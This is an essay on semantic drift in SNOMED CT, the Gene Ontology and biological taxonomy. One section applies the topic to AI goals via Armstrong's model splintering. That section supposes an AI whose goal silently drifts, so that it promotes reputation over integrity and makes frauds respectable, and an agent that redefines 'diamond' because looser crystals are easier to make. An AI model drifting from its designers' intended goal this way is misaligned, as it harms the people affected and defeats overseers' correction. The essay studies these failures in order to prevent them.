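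Curators used to link vague retired terms, such as those ending in "not otherwise specified", to their parent with WAS A. SNOMED International stopped using WAS A for new retirements in July 2018, and such terms now usually receive a REPLACED BY link to the same parent.

Terms are retired for ambiguity almost as often as for duplication. Lee, Minshall and Lau (2026), in *A harmonized SNOMED Clinical Terms components quality assurance framework*, counted 38,888 terms retired as duplicates and 32,800 as ambiguous in the December 2025 release. These are counts of terms, and the number of patient records that use each term varies widely.

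The links are also less reliable than their definitions suggest. One contributor to SNOMED International's *Historical Associations* began checking a sample of 400 for errors, expecting more where the old and new names differ. A hurried look at part of the sample seemed to confirm this, but the check was only half finished and gave no error rates. Software can also treat different types of link as the same. *A Validation Tool (VaPCE) for Postcoordinated SNOMED CT Expressions* describes a program that uses SAME AS and REPLACED BY links to offer users an "equivalent" for each retired code, although a REPLACED BY target is by definition not equivalent.

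### Searching old records without converting them

Instead of converting its records, a hospital can leave the old codes in place, which preserves what the doctor originally entered, and use the links to widen its searches. SNOMED International's *History Supplements* gives the example of a clinical system that counts referrals. The first search misses 738,090 patient records with the retired code "Refer to Radiology department", but a search that also follows SAME AS links finds them.

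The designers of a search can choose from three settings. The strictest follows only one-to-one equivalences and suits software that advises doctors during treatment, where a false match could do harm. A moderate setting, for research and audits, adds links such as REPLACED BY and PARTIALLY EQUIVALENT TO. The broadest follows every type of link, including POSSIBLY EQUIVALENT TO, and suits searches whose results a person will check.

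In the invented hospital, neither a strict nor a moderate search for polycystic ovary syndrome would find any of the 700 old cases. The broadest search would find all 700 and 300 false matches. If a researcher searched for the appearance instead, only 30% of the old records returned would be correct. The same links are therefore good enough for one purpose but useless for another, and a hospital that had permanently converted its records would have had to choose a single compromise for every purpose.

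Some searches return correct results even when the old records are ambiguous. For example, a clinician searching for patients with any type of breast pain finds those with the retired code "Unilateral mastalgia", which means pain in one breast. The code is linked to both left and right breast pain, and the records don't show which one each patient had. Every match is still correct because both are types of breast pain.

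### What happens when the replacement is retired too

A term's replacement may itself be retired a few years later. SNOMED International has rules for combining the links, so that software can connect the oldest term directly to a current one:

| Link from A to B | Later link from B | Resulting link from A |
|---|---|---|
| SAME AS | SAME AS C | SAME AS C |
| SAME AS | REPLACED BY C | REPLACED BY C |
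| SAME AS | POSSIBLY EQUIVALENT TO C or D | POSSIBLY EQUIVALENT TO C or D |
| REPLACED BY | SAME AS C | REPLACED BY C |
| REPLACED BY | POSSIBLY EQUIVALENT TO C or D | POSSIBLY EQUIVALENT TO C or D |

If A already has several candidates, the software replaces each retired candidate with its own successors. For example, if A could mean B or C, and B is retired with D and E as its possible successors, A could then mean C, D or E. The list can shrink again if curators merge two of the candidates.

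Most of these rules are cautious. A chain with any inexact link gives an inexact result. The last row of the table is an exception. When A was REPLACED BY B and B is ambiguous, SNOMED International lets the link from A to B's possible meanings count as POSSIBLY EQUIVALENT TO, which means that one of them matches A exactly. But A was never equivalent to B, so it can't be exactly equivalent to one of B's meanings. By SNOMED International's own definitions, POSSIBLY REPLACED BY would be more accurate.

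Another rule can make an ambiguous term appear to have only one meaning. SNOMED International sometimes hands a term over to another organisation, such as a national centre. If A could mean B or C and the curators hand over B, the rule removes B from A's list of possible meanings, so A appears to mean C. A record that used A to mean B now points to the wrong term. B returns to the list only if its new owner publishes a link back to B.

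### Markwell's case

David Markwell worked through a longer chain in a reply published in SNOMED International's *Working with Historical Associations*, as part of a dispute about storage. Curators had begun to link each retired term directly to current ones so that users wouldn't have to follow chains. Whenever a target was later retired, they had to deactivate the old link and add another, so the file kept growing. Some curators proposed overwriting the target in the existing row instead.

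Markwell labels the terms A to E. For illustration, let A be "Stein–Leventhal syndrome", an old name for polycystic ovary syndrome, and B "polycystic ovarian disease". Let C be "polycystic ovaries", D "polycystic ovary syndrome" and E "polycystic ovary", meaning the ovary's appearance. In Markwell's timeline, the curators retire A as a duplicate of B in 2003 and B as a duplicate of C in 2004. In 2010 they find that C is ambiguous and split it into D and E.

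Markwell compares four ways of keeping the links up to date:

| Method | In 2004 | In 2010, if A and B were as ambiguous as C |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the old links | Keep A to B, and add B to C | Add links from C to D and E. Software follows the chain |
| Add direct links | Also add A to C | Also link A and B to D and E |
| Add direct links and deactivate old ones | Add A to C, deactivate A to B | Link A and B to D and E, deactivate their links to C |
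| Overwrite | Change the target of A's link from B to C | Impossible, so deactivate and add links as above |

(Markwell's text gives C and D as the new targets for A and B, a slip for D and E.)

Overwriting fails even in this simple version. Each row in the file holds one target, and curators may change the target but not the type of link, so they can't turn the row "A SAME AS C" into two POSSIBLY EQUIVALENT TO rows. They would have to overwrite some links and deactivate others, and the file would record similar events in two different ways.

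The problem is harder if A never shared C's ambiguity. "Stein–Leventhal syndrome" always meant the syndrome, so A should point to D alone. But if A is the same as B, and B is the same as C, then A must be as ambiguous as C, so one of the earlier judgements was wrong. In Markwell's version, the 2003 judgement was wrong, and the repair is to deactivate "A SAME AS B", add "A SAME AS D", and keep B's link to C.

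At first, all four methods lead software to the same wrong answer, that A could mean D or E, but they differ in how easily a curator can find the mistake. If curators kept the old links, they can see that somebody equated A with B in 2003 and can check that judgement. If they overwrote them, the current file contains only "A SAME AS C", and it looks as though somebody compared Stein–Leventhal syndrome with polycystic ovaries, which nobody did. A curator then has no reason to look at B. Meanwhile, a strict search for the syndrome leaves out women whose doctors diagnosed it unambiguously.

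Overwriting can still produce the right link, because a curator who notices the mistake can change A's target from C to D. But the current file then looks as if A had always pointed to D, even though hospitals counted A's patients together with C's between 2004 and 2010. An analyst who repeats an old study and gets a different number would find nothing in the file to explain it. Hospitals that still use an older release would also disagree with those that have updated, for no visible reason.

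On 15 October 2018, SNOMED International's Modeling Advisory Group decided to allow links to be overwritten, a decision that SNOMED International's *Association Reference Set* still cites. One argument for this is that SNOMED CT's full release keeps every earlier version of each row, including overwritten links, although the smaller file that many users install has only the current values. Ceusters and Bona explain in *Representing SNOMED CT Concept Evolutions using Process Profiles* that each change adds a new dated row under the same identifier, so in theory anybody can reconstruct the earlier releases.

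Markwell conceded this but replied that people who don't use the full release will miss the change. If he were starting from scratch, he would add direct links for convenience, keep old links that are still true, and deactivate only those that have turned out to be false. This takes more rows, but users get a direct answer and curators can still see how it was reached. His argument is stronger than the group's wherever somebody may need to trace an error, and there will be many such cases in an ontology with 32,800 terms retired for ambiguity.

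### When a goal's concept splits

Agents face a corresponding problem, which the AI alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong calls model splintering. In a 2022 podcast interview (AXRP, episode 18), he defines it as what happens when the features or concepts on which someone built a goal break down. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer Armstrong co-wrote, describes the hoped-for remedy as the ability to extend a concept or goal safely from the context that defined it to a more general one.

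In one of Armstrong's examples, Homer programs an ancient Greek AI to increase people's honour. Homer would have thought of honour as a single, well-defined thing. People have since separated it into reputation, personal integrity, chastity, the right to go first, readiness for vengeance and more. The original goal doesn't determine which of these the AI should increase.

A list of the parts of honour doesn't show which type of link to use. If honour meant just one of the parts, a curator would use POSSIBLY EQUIVALENT TO, and the AI would have to find out which part. If it meant all of them together, the curator would use PARTIALLY EQUIVALENT TO, and the AI should promote vengeance along with integrity.

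The problem can stay hidden because different readings of the old goal can give the same value in every familiar case. Suppose reputation and integrity are each scored from 0 to 1, and the two scores were equal for everyone Homer had in mind. He could have meant reputation, integrity, or the average of the two, and all three would give the same number for those people. But a successful fraud with a reputation of 1 and an integrity of 0 would score 1, 0 or 0.5 depending on the reading, and the old goal doesn't determine which score is right.

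An agent could use this to detect a split by keeping several formulas that fit the old cases and comparing them on the outcomes it is considering. If they all lead to the same action, it can go ahead, just as the clinician can count every patient with pain in one breast. If they lead to different actions, it needs more information, and perhaps only its designers can supply it.

Armstrong's analysis and Markwell's together show why the comparison has to start from the original goal. Suppose Homer's AI revises its world model in two steps. Its first new model represents reputation but not integrity, so it translates "increase honour" as "increase reputation", which fits every case it has. The next model distinguishes the two. If the AI now translates only its latest goal, it finds no ambiguity, because "increase reputation" is clear in the new model. It would have to go back to Homer's own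 examples to notice that integrity fits them equally well. In Markwell's chain, an early mistake made a clear term look ambiguous. Here an early mistake hides a real ambiguity, which is more dangerous because an agent that sees no ambiguity has no reason to stop.

For an agent, then, the equivalent of keeping the old links is a record like this one:

| Stage | Goal | Basis for the translation |
|---|---|---|
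| Original | Increase honour | Homer's examples, and his reason: he wants people to keep their promises |
| First revision | Increase reputation | Everyone in the examples had a good reputation |
| Second revision | Increase reputation, even without integrity | None, carried over from the previous stage |

The table shows that the mistake was made at the first revision. The designers could undo that step and translate the original goal directly into the newest model. If the AI had overwritten each goal with the next, the designers would find only an instruction to increase reputation and might take it for Homer's own instruction.

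The entry for Homer's reason is important because a dated list of changes doesn't show why each one was made. Ceusters and Bona imagine a computer simulation of an aquarium whose colour-blind editor labels each fish with the name of its colour. An observer who saw only the change might conclude that the real goldfish had the word "orange" on their bodies. An agent's log should likewise record whether the agent revised a concept because of a discovery, a correction, or convenience.

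The old world model is worth keeping as well, since part of a goal's meaning may be found only there. SNOMED CT's curators once had to split a term about the position of a baby's head during labour. Its name didn't mention that the labour was obstructed. The curators learned this from the term's place in the 2002 hierarchy and from the older classification it had come from, and they wrote the obstruction into both new terms. Health records often don't store which release was in force when the doctor made an entry, and SNOMED International's *Historical Analytics* reports that its contributors had not heard of any that do. An agent's designers could avoid this gap by storing each instruction with the version of the world model in which they wrote it.

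Keeping such a log takes little effort compared with the harm a wrong goal can do, but the log can restore only the goal. A hospital that finds a faulty link can correct it and run its 2009 report again. If Homer's AI has spent years making frauds respectable before the fault is found, correcting the translation will not undo what it has done.

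## When does a new definition change what a term refers to?

When curators rewrite a term's definition but keep its identifier, as they did with GO:0003700, the old annotations stay accurate only if the new definition describes the same thing. The OBO Foundry's Principle 19 therefore requires a new term whenever a change to the definition would substantially change what the term refers to. OBO Foundry's *Newsletter Issue 8* (2025), which announced the principle's approval, states that it is meant to protect users from "semantic drift", or meaning drift, in which a term comes to refer to something else while its identifier or label stays the same.

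The rule applies to a term's logical relations as well as its text, because both convey what the term means. It allows small changes for grammar or clarity. Curators decide case by case whether a change is small, but they must consider user feedback.

The OBO Foundry illustrates the rule with "phosphoprotein", defined as "A protein that includes at least one phosphorylated residue", meaning a residue with a phosphate group attached. If a study finds 2,000 previously unknown phosphoproteins, the curators have nothing to change, because the term always referred to every protein of this kind. The study only adds to the list of known examples.

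### Four terms from the Gene Ontology

Curators need the rule most when they have a reason to change the wording. Leonelli, Diehl and colleagues (2011), in *How the gene ontology evolves*, describe several such cases. Sabina Leonelli asked Gene Ontology curators by email for examples of changes to its biological content, and four people contributed cases and became her co-authors. They chose examples that they considered typical, significant and easy to explain, so the study shows what kinds of change occur but not how often. It groups them by five causes:

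| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
| An inconsistency in the ontology | "Serotonin secretion" was a subtype of "neurotransmitter secretion", but in inflammation serotonin acts on cells other than neurons |
| Extension to new fields or species | "Immune response" came to include the responses of insects and plants |
| Different usage among biologists | Animal and plant biologists meant different things by "gametogenesis" |
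| A discovery | Bacteria turned out to have a cytoskeleton |
| New types of relation | Curators began to use "regulates" for a process that controls another without being part of it |

The curators made these changes years before Principle 19 existed, so they didn't violate it. But the cases are a good test of whether anyone could apply it.

The conoid is a structure at one end of certain single-celled parasites. Biologists saw under electron microscopes that it consists of fibres, and they assumed these were microtubules, hollow tubes of a protein called tubulin. The curators of the Gene Ontology therefore defined the conoid as coiled microtubules in a particular part of the parasite and listed it as a subtype of "microtubule". Researchers later found that the fibres are made mostly of tubulin but have a markedly different structure from microtubules. The curators removed the relation to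 "microtubule" and rewrote the definition.

The new definition of "conoid" is the clearest correction in the study. Biologists had been looking at the same structure all along and had made a mistake about its composition. Both definitions are attempts to describe the same object in the same micrographs, so the term still refers to the same thing. A literal reading would instead suggest an almost complete change of referents, because the old definition referred to nothing, there being no coiled microtubules in that place, and the new one refers to every conoid.

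The philosopher Saul Kripke explained in *Naming and Necessity*, a series of lectures from 1970, how a name can keep its reference when the description people associate with it is mistaken. He opposed the view that a name refers to whatever fits that description. In his account, people can fix what a name refers to by an initial act of naming, often in the presence of the thing, and later speakers inherit the reference from earlier ones. A description may help people pick the thing out at the start, but the thing doesn't have to fit it.

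Hilary Putnam made a similar argument about kinds of substance. He held that "water" refers to whatever has the same nature as the samples people called water, so it referred to H₂O long before anyone knew any chemistry. A liquid that looked and tasted the same but had a different composition wouldn't be water.

Putnam's account helps with "cytoskeleton", the network of protein filaments that supports a cell from within. For decades, biologists had seen cytoskeletons only in eukaryotes, organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals, plants and fungi. The Gene Ontology's definition therefore referred to the internal framework "of eukaryotic cells". When biologists found similar filaments in bacteria, the curators deleted the word "eukaryotic".

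Unlike the phosphoproteins, the bacterial filaments fit the new wording but not the old. Whether the referent changed depends on why "eukaryotic" was in the old definition. If it recorded a belief about where cytoskeletons occur, the curators corrected a false belief, but if it restricted what counts as a cytoskeleton, they widened the term. Leonelli and colleagues' account supports the first reading. Biologists had thought that bacteria lacked cytoskeletons because they had never seen one there, and the curators had followed a standard textbook definition. The biology supports it too, since some of the bacterial proteins are related to the tubulin and actin in animal cells. In Putnam's terms, they are plausibly of the same nature as the original samples.

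The curators made the opposite choice for some enzyme complexes of the citric acid cycle, a series of reactions from which cells obtain energy. The ontology placed these complexes inside the mitochondrion, but bacteria have similar complexes and no mitochondria. The curators added "mitochondrial" to the old term's label rather than widen its definition. They then created a general term with the old label and a separate term for complexes in the cytosol, the fluid of the cell. An old annotation therefore still implied that an enzyme was in a mitochondrion. Widening "cytoskeleton" lost no such information, because every annotation names a gene product, which identifies the species.

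The definition of "gametogenesis" changed because the ontology expanded to include plants in 2001, not because of a discovery. The original definition, "generation, maintenance, and proliferation of gametes", was written with animals in mind. Plant biologists use the word for the formation of a gametophyte, the stage of a plant's life that can produce gametes. The curators kept the term for the first meaning, specified that a gamete is "a haploid reproductive cell", and added "gametophyte development" for the second. Annotations of animal genes still referred to the same process. Any annotation that had used the word in the botanists' sense would now be attached to the wrong term, and only a search of the old annotations could show whether there were any.

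The curators also dropped "proliferation" from the definition, which might have slightly narrowed what the term refers to. Mature eggs and sperm don't divide, but the cells they develop from do. A gene that controls those earlier divisions could have fitted the old definition but not the new one. Checking the publications behind the annotations would show whether anybody had used the term that way.

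The term "immune response" changed twice. At first the ontology treated it as a synonym of "defense response". At a meeting in November 2005, the curators considered how the immune system learns to tolerate harmless substances in food. Such tolerance is a regulatory immune response, but it doesn't defend the body against anything, so they separated the two terms. This change was a correction, because treating the terms as synonyms conflicted with what immunologists already knew.

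The other revision, completed in September 2006, extended the term from higher vertebrates to insects and plants. Biologists who study those organisms already spoke of their "immune systems". An insect that walls off a parasite with melanin resembles a person who makes antibodies in some ways but not in others. If the old term got its reference from samples of mouse and human responses, more biological research wouldn't determine whether the insect's response is of the same kind, because that depends on which similarities matter.

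In 1973 the philosopher Hartry Field proposed that a term can refer partially to more than one thing. His example was "mass" in Newton's physics. Relativity distinguishes rest mass, which doesn't depend on speed, from relativistic mass, which increases with it. Newtonian physicists believed that momentum is mass times velocity, which is exactly true only of relativistic mass, and that an object's mass doesn't depend on its speed, which is true only of rest mass. On Field's account, a sentence containing the old term is true if it is true on both readings, false if it is false on both, and otherwise neither true nor false.

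By this rule, the old statement "mice have immune responses" is true, but "only vertebrates have immune responses" is neither true nor false, because it is true on the narrow reading and false on the wide one. A curator who widens such a term is settling a question that the old usage left open, not correcting a mistake or making the term refer to something wholly new.

### Do terms refer to things or to concepts?

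The phrase "in reality" in Principle 19 reflects a position called ontological realism. *Ontological realism* (Smith and Ceusters, 2010) advises the builders of scientific ontologies to treat each term as referring to a type, something repeatable that can have any number of instances. The word "AIDS" refers to a type in "AIDS is caused by the HIV virus", but to a particular collection of cases in "AIDS is spreading very rapidly through Asia". On this view, those making a revision either describe the same type better or admit that there was no such type. Smith and Ceusters count it as a scientific achievement to discover that "diabetes" is ambiguous between diabetes mellitus, a disease of blood sugar, and diabetes insipidus, a disorder of water balance.

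Realism also restricts what an ontology can be about. *What is an Ontology?* (2018) explains that a realist can build an ontology of zebrafish anatomy but not unicorn anatomy, while someone who thinks ontologies describe concepts could build either.

James Cimino took the concept as the basic unit in *Desiderata for Controlled Medical Vocabularies in the Twenty-First Century* (1998). One of his requirements is "concept permanence", which means that once curators have created a concept, they must never change its meaning. They may rename "pacemaker" as "implantable pacemaker" when they add a term for another kind of pacemaker, but they may not rename "non-A-non-B hepatitis" as "hepatitis C". Doctors used the older diagnosis when they couldn't attribute a case to either of the two hepatitis viruses then known, so a patient who received it in 1980 didn't necessarily have hepatitis C. SNOMED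 International applies the same rule to codes in *Medical Vocabularies* (2026), and now discourages the word "concept".

Cimino also warned that a term's meaning can change even when nobody edits the term. For example, "hepatitis, not elsewhere classified" covers any hepatitis that the other terms don't, so it covers less each time curators add a term for a more specific kind of hepatitis.

The two positions agree about most revisions, since both require a new code for a new meaning, but they can disagree about the conoid. If the term expressed the idea of coiled microtubules in a certain place, the curators changed that idea when they removed the microtubules from the definition, and concept permanence would require a new term. A defender of concepts could reply that the idea was only of a structure at the end of the parasite, and that its being made of microtubules was a belief about it.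 But then somebody has to decide which statements belong to the concept. Papineau (1996) raises this difficulty for any view on which scientific terms get their meaning from theories: "Exactly which assumptions are supposed to contribute to theoretical definitions?"

Realists also need a way to tell when a new definition changes what a term refers to. Smith and Ceusters admit they have no simple method for working out which terms refer to types, and they leave the decision to the scientists in each field. They advise ontology builders to assume that every term refers to a type, but to keep in mind that any given term may not.

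Merrill (2010) accepted many of Smith and Ceusters's criticisms of older vocabularies but argued that their good proposals neither follow from their realism nor require it. They replied that his critique has little relevance to the success of their method, because a person who doesn't believe in types can treat talk of them as a figure of speech and still get the practical benefits. That reply concedes much of Merrill's point, because if the method works either way, its success is no evidence for the metaphysics. Mayor and Robinson (2014), in *Ontological Realism and Classification*, also found that the Gene Ontology departs from its realist principles in some respects.

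An agent can also do without a theory of types if it makes the weaker assumption that a definition can be wrong about the thing it is meant to define.

### Recording why a term changed

If definitions can be wrong, curators should record what kind of mistake they are correcting. Ceusters and Smith (2006), in *A Realism-Based Approach to the Evolution of Biomedical Ontologies*, distinguish four reasons for changing an ontology:

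- The world has changed, for example because a new drug exists.
- Scientists understand the world differently.
- The curators have changed their minds about what is relevant to the ontology's purpose.
- The curators have found an editing mistake, such as a duplicate.

They then classify each term by whether what it is meant to refer to exists and is relevant, whether the curators believe that it exists and is relevant, and whether the term refers to what they intended, to something else, or to nothing. This gives 15 possible combinations, nine for terms in the ontology and six for terms left out. Only three are fully correct: including a term that refers as intended to a relevant thing, leaving out something that doesn't exist, and leaving out something irrelevant.

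Without the comparison to reality, only five of the 15 combinations can be told apart. A curator who rightly leaves out phlogiston then looks the same as one who has never heard of oxygen, because in both cases the ontology lacks a term for something the curator doesn't believe in.

Ceusters and Smith acknowledge that only someone with a "god's eye perspective" could fill in the facts. They instead judge each version by the beliefs behind the next one. Suppose the editors of a chemistry ontology include phlogiston but make a slip in the entry, so that it doesn't refer to what they intended. In the second version they correct the slip and record an improvement of one error. In the third they decide that phlogiston doesn't exist and delete the entry. Under Ceusters and Smith's scoring, the entry in the first version now counts as four errors and the one in the second as three. The correction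 improved the entry only slightly, though the editors had thought it made the entry correct.

This method works only if later versions tend to be better informed, and SNOMED CT gives some reason to doubt that they are. Ceusters, Spackman and Smith, in *Would SNOMED CT benefit from Realism-Based Ontology Evolution?* (2007), examined 125,426 changes to its terms over ten releases. One code for a capsule of saquinavir, an HIV drug, was modified eight times. Curators retired it in 2003 as a duplicate of a code for another form of the drug and restored it a year later. They retired it again in July 2004, restored it in January 2005, and retired it a third time that July. Nothing about the drug, or about what scientists knew of it, explains these reversals.

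The history files also don't show whether a change was made because the world changed or because knowledge of it did. In 2007 the curators retired the bacterium *Ehrlichia risticii* as outdated and replaced it with *Neorickettsia risticii*. From the files alone, a reader couldn't tell whether one species had died out, had evolved into another, or had been placed in the wrong genus. Ceusters and colleagues had to look outside SNOMED CT to find a 2001 recommendation to reclassify it. Because the reasons were missing, they could count changes but not sort them into the 15 types. *Applying Evolutionary Terminology Auditing to SNOMED CT* (Ceusters 2010), a later audit of 18 versions, found minimal improvement in the terms. Far fewer changes than expected reflected a change in the world or in the curators' understanding of it.

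### Measuring drift

A program can look for signs of drift even where curators have not recorded why they made a change. In *Concept drift and how to identify it*, Wang, Schlobach and Klein (2011) divide meaning into three parts that a program can compare: the label, the intension (the properties that define the term) and the extension (its instances). If terms have permanent identifiers, the program compares each term with its earlier versions. Otherwise, it matches each term with the most similar one in the next version of the ontology and measures how much the two differ.

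The program would produce the following results for the cases above. The last column gives the most plausible judgement about the referent, which would not be available to the program.

| Term | Label | Definition or relations | Known instances | Referent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phosphoprotein | Same | Same | 2,000 more | Same |
| Hepatitis, not elsewhere classified | Same | Same | Fewer | Changed |
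| Conoid | Same | Changed | Same | Same |
| Cytoskeleton | Same | Changed | More | Probably the same |
| Immune response, 2006 | Same | Changed | More | Left open by the old usage |

"Cytoskeleton" and "immune response" have identical measurements, although the case for a correction is much stronger for "cytoskeleton". Counting instances is especially misleading. One simple measure divides the number of instances that two versions share by the number that appear in either. If biologists knew of 3,000 phosphoproteins before the study and 5,000 after it, the result would be 0.6, which suggests a lot of drift even though the term is stable. A reviewer of *Predicting Concept Drift in Linked Data* objected to a related measure because adding or removing a single instance, even in a very large class, would count as drift.

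*On the Semantics of Concept Drift* avoids this by following the philosopher Gottlob Frege, who held that a concept's sense lies in its intension. It therefore counts only a change in the concept's defining properties as drift. This criterion gives the right answer for phosphoproteins but the wrong one for the conoid.

In *Expanding Evolutionary Terminology Auditing with Historic Formal and Linguistic Intensions* (2019), Ceusters and Mullin traced 403,360 SNOMED CT terms through 34 versions, from January 2002 to July 2018. They had no patient data coded in different versions, so they compared labels and relations but not instances. Only 15% of the terms had kept the same set of broader terms above them. The other 85% didn't necessarily change their referents, since a curator who inserts a new level into the hierarchy changes the set for everything below it. Some terms probably lost broader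 terms by accident. Acne, for example, no longer counted as a disorder of the skin, although nobody had discovered anything new about acne or decided to mean something else by the word.

The labels gave stronger evidence of drift. Curators had documented only 19% of label changes. Ceusters and Mullin used a program with 99 substitution rules to discard most of the harmless rewordings among the rest, which left more than 48,000 changes. They read a random sample of 200 terms and found a clear shift in meaning in 15, which suggests that roughly 2,000 to 6,000 of the remaining changes were shifts in meaning.

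In one of the 15, "Number of previous abortions" became "Number of previous induced termination of pregnancy" under the same code. Doctors often use "abortion" for miscarriages too, so a woman whose old record counts two miscarriages would now appear to have chosen to end two pregnancies. SNOMED CT's rule against changing the meaning of a code should have prevented this. Ceusters and Bona also found that curators had moved a term from one top-level category to another without retiring it, although the documentation prohibits this as a significant change in meaning.

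### An agent that redefines its goal

An agent that revises a concept in its goal has to determine whether it had misunderstood the thing it was pursuing or is now pursuing something else. It can't tell which by comparing the old definition with the new one.

When Arbital's diamond maximiser learns about nuclei, it has to replace its definition of carbon atoms, which described them as basic objects. Taken literally, that definition refers to nothing, like the old definition of the conoid, but an agent that went on making diamonds would have kept its goal. Another agent might redefine "diamond" as "any hard, transparent crystal" because such crystals are easier to make. The record of this change would have the same form as the first, with an old definition, a new definition and one unchanged identifier.

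Biologists had micrographs of the conoid, so they could identify the structure without relying on the definition. The designers could likewise give an agent samples of diamond. If a new definition excluded the samples, the agent would have reason to suspect that its target had changed. The agent couldn't use samples to detect the looser definition, however, because every clear diamond is also a hard, transparent crystal. It would also need to ask, as Putnam does, what the samples are made of and whether the new crystals share that nature. Quartz doesn't, so it isn't diamond. Whether diamond made of carbon-14 counts may remain undecided, as it did for the insects' immune response.

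An agent can be right about what a term refers to and still misunderstand what its designers want. Suppose they ask it to find an antibiotic and forbid any drug that attacks the cytoskeleton, because such a drug could poison the patient's own cells. The agent learns that bacteria have cytoskeletons too and correctly widens its concept, as the Gene Ontology's curators did. It then rejects a drug that breaks up bacterial filaments and leaves human ones alone, though the designers would want that drug. They wrote the rule when they thought that only eukaryotes had cytoskeletons, so they saw no need to limit it to the patient's cells.

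The curators' treatment of the citric acid cycle suggests a safer method. The agent could keep the narrower concept in its goal under a more precise label, such as "eukaryotic cytoskeleton", and use the wider one in its beliefs until the designers tell it which they meant. This wouldn't always work, though. A goal that kept the old concept of the conoid would be about coiled microtubules that don't exist. To decide whether to keep an old condition, the agent has to know whether its designers required it or merely believed it was true, and a definition lists both in the same way.

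## Can a name be tied to an example instead of a definition?

Biologists tie the name of a species or genus to an example, called its type, rather than to a definition. The type of a species is usually one preserved specimen, such as a pressed grass in a herbarium, and the type of a genus is one of its species. A species name applies to whatever species its type specimen belongs to, even if everything the discoverer wrote about that species turns out to be wrong.

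Two rules keep names in use when biologists reclassify species. If they split a species, the part that contains the type keeps the old name, and the other parts take other names. If they merge two species, the result contains two types, each with a name. Under the rule of priority, the merged species usually keeps the older name, and the younger becomes a synonym. Biologists can follow both rules without agreeing on what a species is. Sterner, Witteveen and Franz (2020), in *Coordinating dissent as an alternative to consensus classification*, quote a botanist who recommended types in 1898 because they gave biologists "a designation ready for the final entity" while their ideas about that entity were still changing.

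Mondo's curators give every part of a split disease a new identifier, but a taxonomist who splits a species reuses the old name for a smaller group. Someone who finds the name in an old record can't tell from the name alone which group the recorder meant.

### The Andropogon grasses

In *Names Are Not Good Enough*, Franz, Chen and colleagues measured how often this happens in a group of *Andropogon* grasses from the eastern United States. They compared 11 classifications, published between 1889 and 2015, that cover the same plants and differ only in how they divide them. In 1933 Small recognised three species, in 1968 Radford, Ahles and Bell recognised one, and in 2015 Alan Weakley recognised seven. The single species of 1968 took the name *A. virginicus*, which Linnaeus had published in 1753, the year from which botanists count priority.

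One of the splits concerns *A. capillipes*, which Weakley described in 2006 as one species with a dryland and a wetland variant. By 2015 he treated the variants as two species, one of which kept the name *A. capillipes* while the other became *A. dealbatus*. A record of *A. capillipes* that follows the 2006 classification could therefore be of either species.

*A. virginicus* is the only name that appears in all 11 classifications, and it has had six meanings. It stood for one group in 1889, 1983 and 2003, for a smaller group in 1933 and again since 2006, and for four other groups in 1948, 1950, 1968 and 1979. Hackel distinguished seven groups in 1889 that Weakley also recognised in 2015, but none of them has the same name in both classifications.

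Ordinary users run into the same problem. On iNaturalist, a website where volunteers identify photographs of wildlife, one user objected to how a split in *A. glomeratus* was handled. Volunteers in Texas had changed some of their records to *A. tenuispatheus* by hand. The user warned that *A. glomeratus* would look like the more common species there, even though all of those plants should count as *A. tenuispatheus*.

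### Names according to a source

Taxonomists can remove the ambiguity by adding a source to the name. "*A. virginicus* sec. Weakley (2015)" means the group to which Weakley gave that name in 2015, where "sec." is short for the Latin *secundum*, "according to". Franz and colleagues call this a taxonomic concept label. Two labels can share a name and still stand for different groups, so an expert has to record which of five possible relations holds between the groups. The counts below come from 12 comparisons between classifications, ten of them between consecutive classifications.

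| Later group compared with earlier group | Example | Pairs with the same name | Pairs with different names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | *A. capillipes* in 1950 and in 1948 | 33 | 27 |
| Includes | *A. virginicus* in 1968 and in 1950 | 2 | 56 |
| Included in | *A. capillipes* in 2015 and in 2014 | 9 | 84 |
| Overlaps | *A. glomeratus* in 1950 and in 1948 | 5 | 5 |
| Separate | *A. capillipes* in 1950, *A. virginicus* in 1948 | 0 | 603 |

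Of the 49 pairs of groups with the same name, 33 were identical. The other 16 had to overlap, because two groups that correctly bear the same name both contain its type. But 27 of the 60 pairs of identical groups had different names, so a search by name would have missed these matches.

Blomquist in 1948 and Hitchcock and Chase in 1950 each recognised a species called *A. glomeratus*, but each included plants that the other placed in *A. virginicus*. This kind of overlap is the hardest case. The plants that both placed in *A. glomeratus* had no name of their own in either classification. A database can merge the records of two identical groups and keep those of separate groups apart. If one group includes the other, the database can move records from the narrower group to the broader one, but not the reverse. If the groups only partly overlap, it can't safely move records in either direction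 unless a lower level of the classification shows which plants they share.

Weakley, a co-author, supplied 88 relations, and a program derived 824 from them. For example, he entered that *A. capillipes* was the same group in 1950 as in 1948. The program assumes that two species in one classification share no plants, so it could infer that the *A. capillipes* of 1950 was separate from the *A. virginicus* of 1948. It can also detect contradictions, and an expert who is unsure can enter two relations joined by "or". But the results depend on one botanist's reading of the 11 classifications, two of which are his own.

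A label identifies a source but doesn't explain why its author drew the boundary there. *Codex Mutabilis* (2026) points out that the international rules for naming animals don't specify how to store the decisions behind a name change, so a taxonomist who wants the reasons has to search the literature. The paper proposes a preserved, peer-reviewed record of each change, which is close to what Ceusters and Smith wanted for ontologies.

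### Can scientists share data without agreeing on meanings?

Sterner and colleagues build a general argument on the taxonomists' practice. Most biomedical ontologies depend on agreement about definitions. In 2018, for instance, the OBO Foundry tentatively counted a question as settled if several independent laboratories had reached the same conclusion over a year and less than 10% of published opinion dissented. If a term remained controversial, its curators could leave it out or choose a side and add a note.

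Taxonomists seldom have that much agreement. Franz and Thau (2010), in *Biological Taxonomy and Ontology Development*, cite a comparison of 12 classifications of German mosses. Of the 1,548 groups recognised in 2000, only 13.3% had kept both their name and their boundary since 1927. Taxonomists still exchange data because they agree on how to apply a name, and they publish its type, a description and a list of synonyms so that others can translate it. Sterner and colleagues conclude that scientists can share data without agreeing on what their terms mean if they agree on how to coordinate their disagreements.

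They add that forcing agreement can do harm. An American database of plant records includes some rare orchids that botanists have classified as one, two or three species, in four different genera. The database accepts records under a single classification, although scientists and wildlife managers use at least four others. Combining their records by name can produce wrong counts and locations for a rare orchid's populations, and conservationists may act on those errors.

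Among 151 classifications of birds, researchers also found 19,260 combinations of a name and a meaning, only 11 of which all the authorities used consistently. This is a strict test, since a single dissenting authority rules out a combination. Even so, it suggests that the traditional rules of types and priority only partly coordinate how names are used, so somebody still has to compare the groups.

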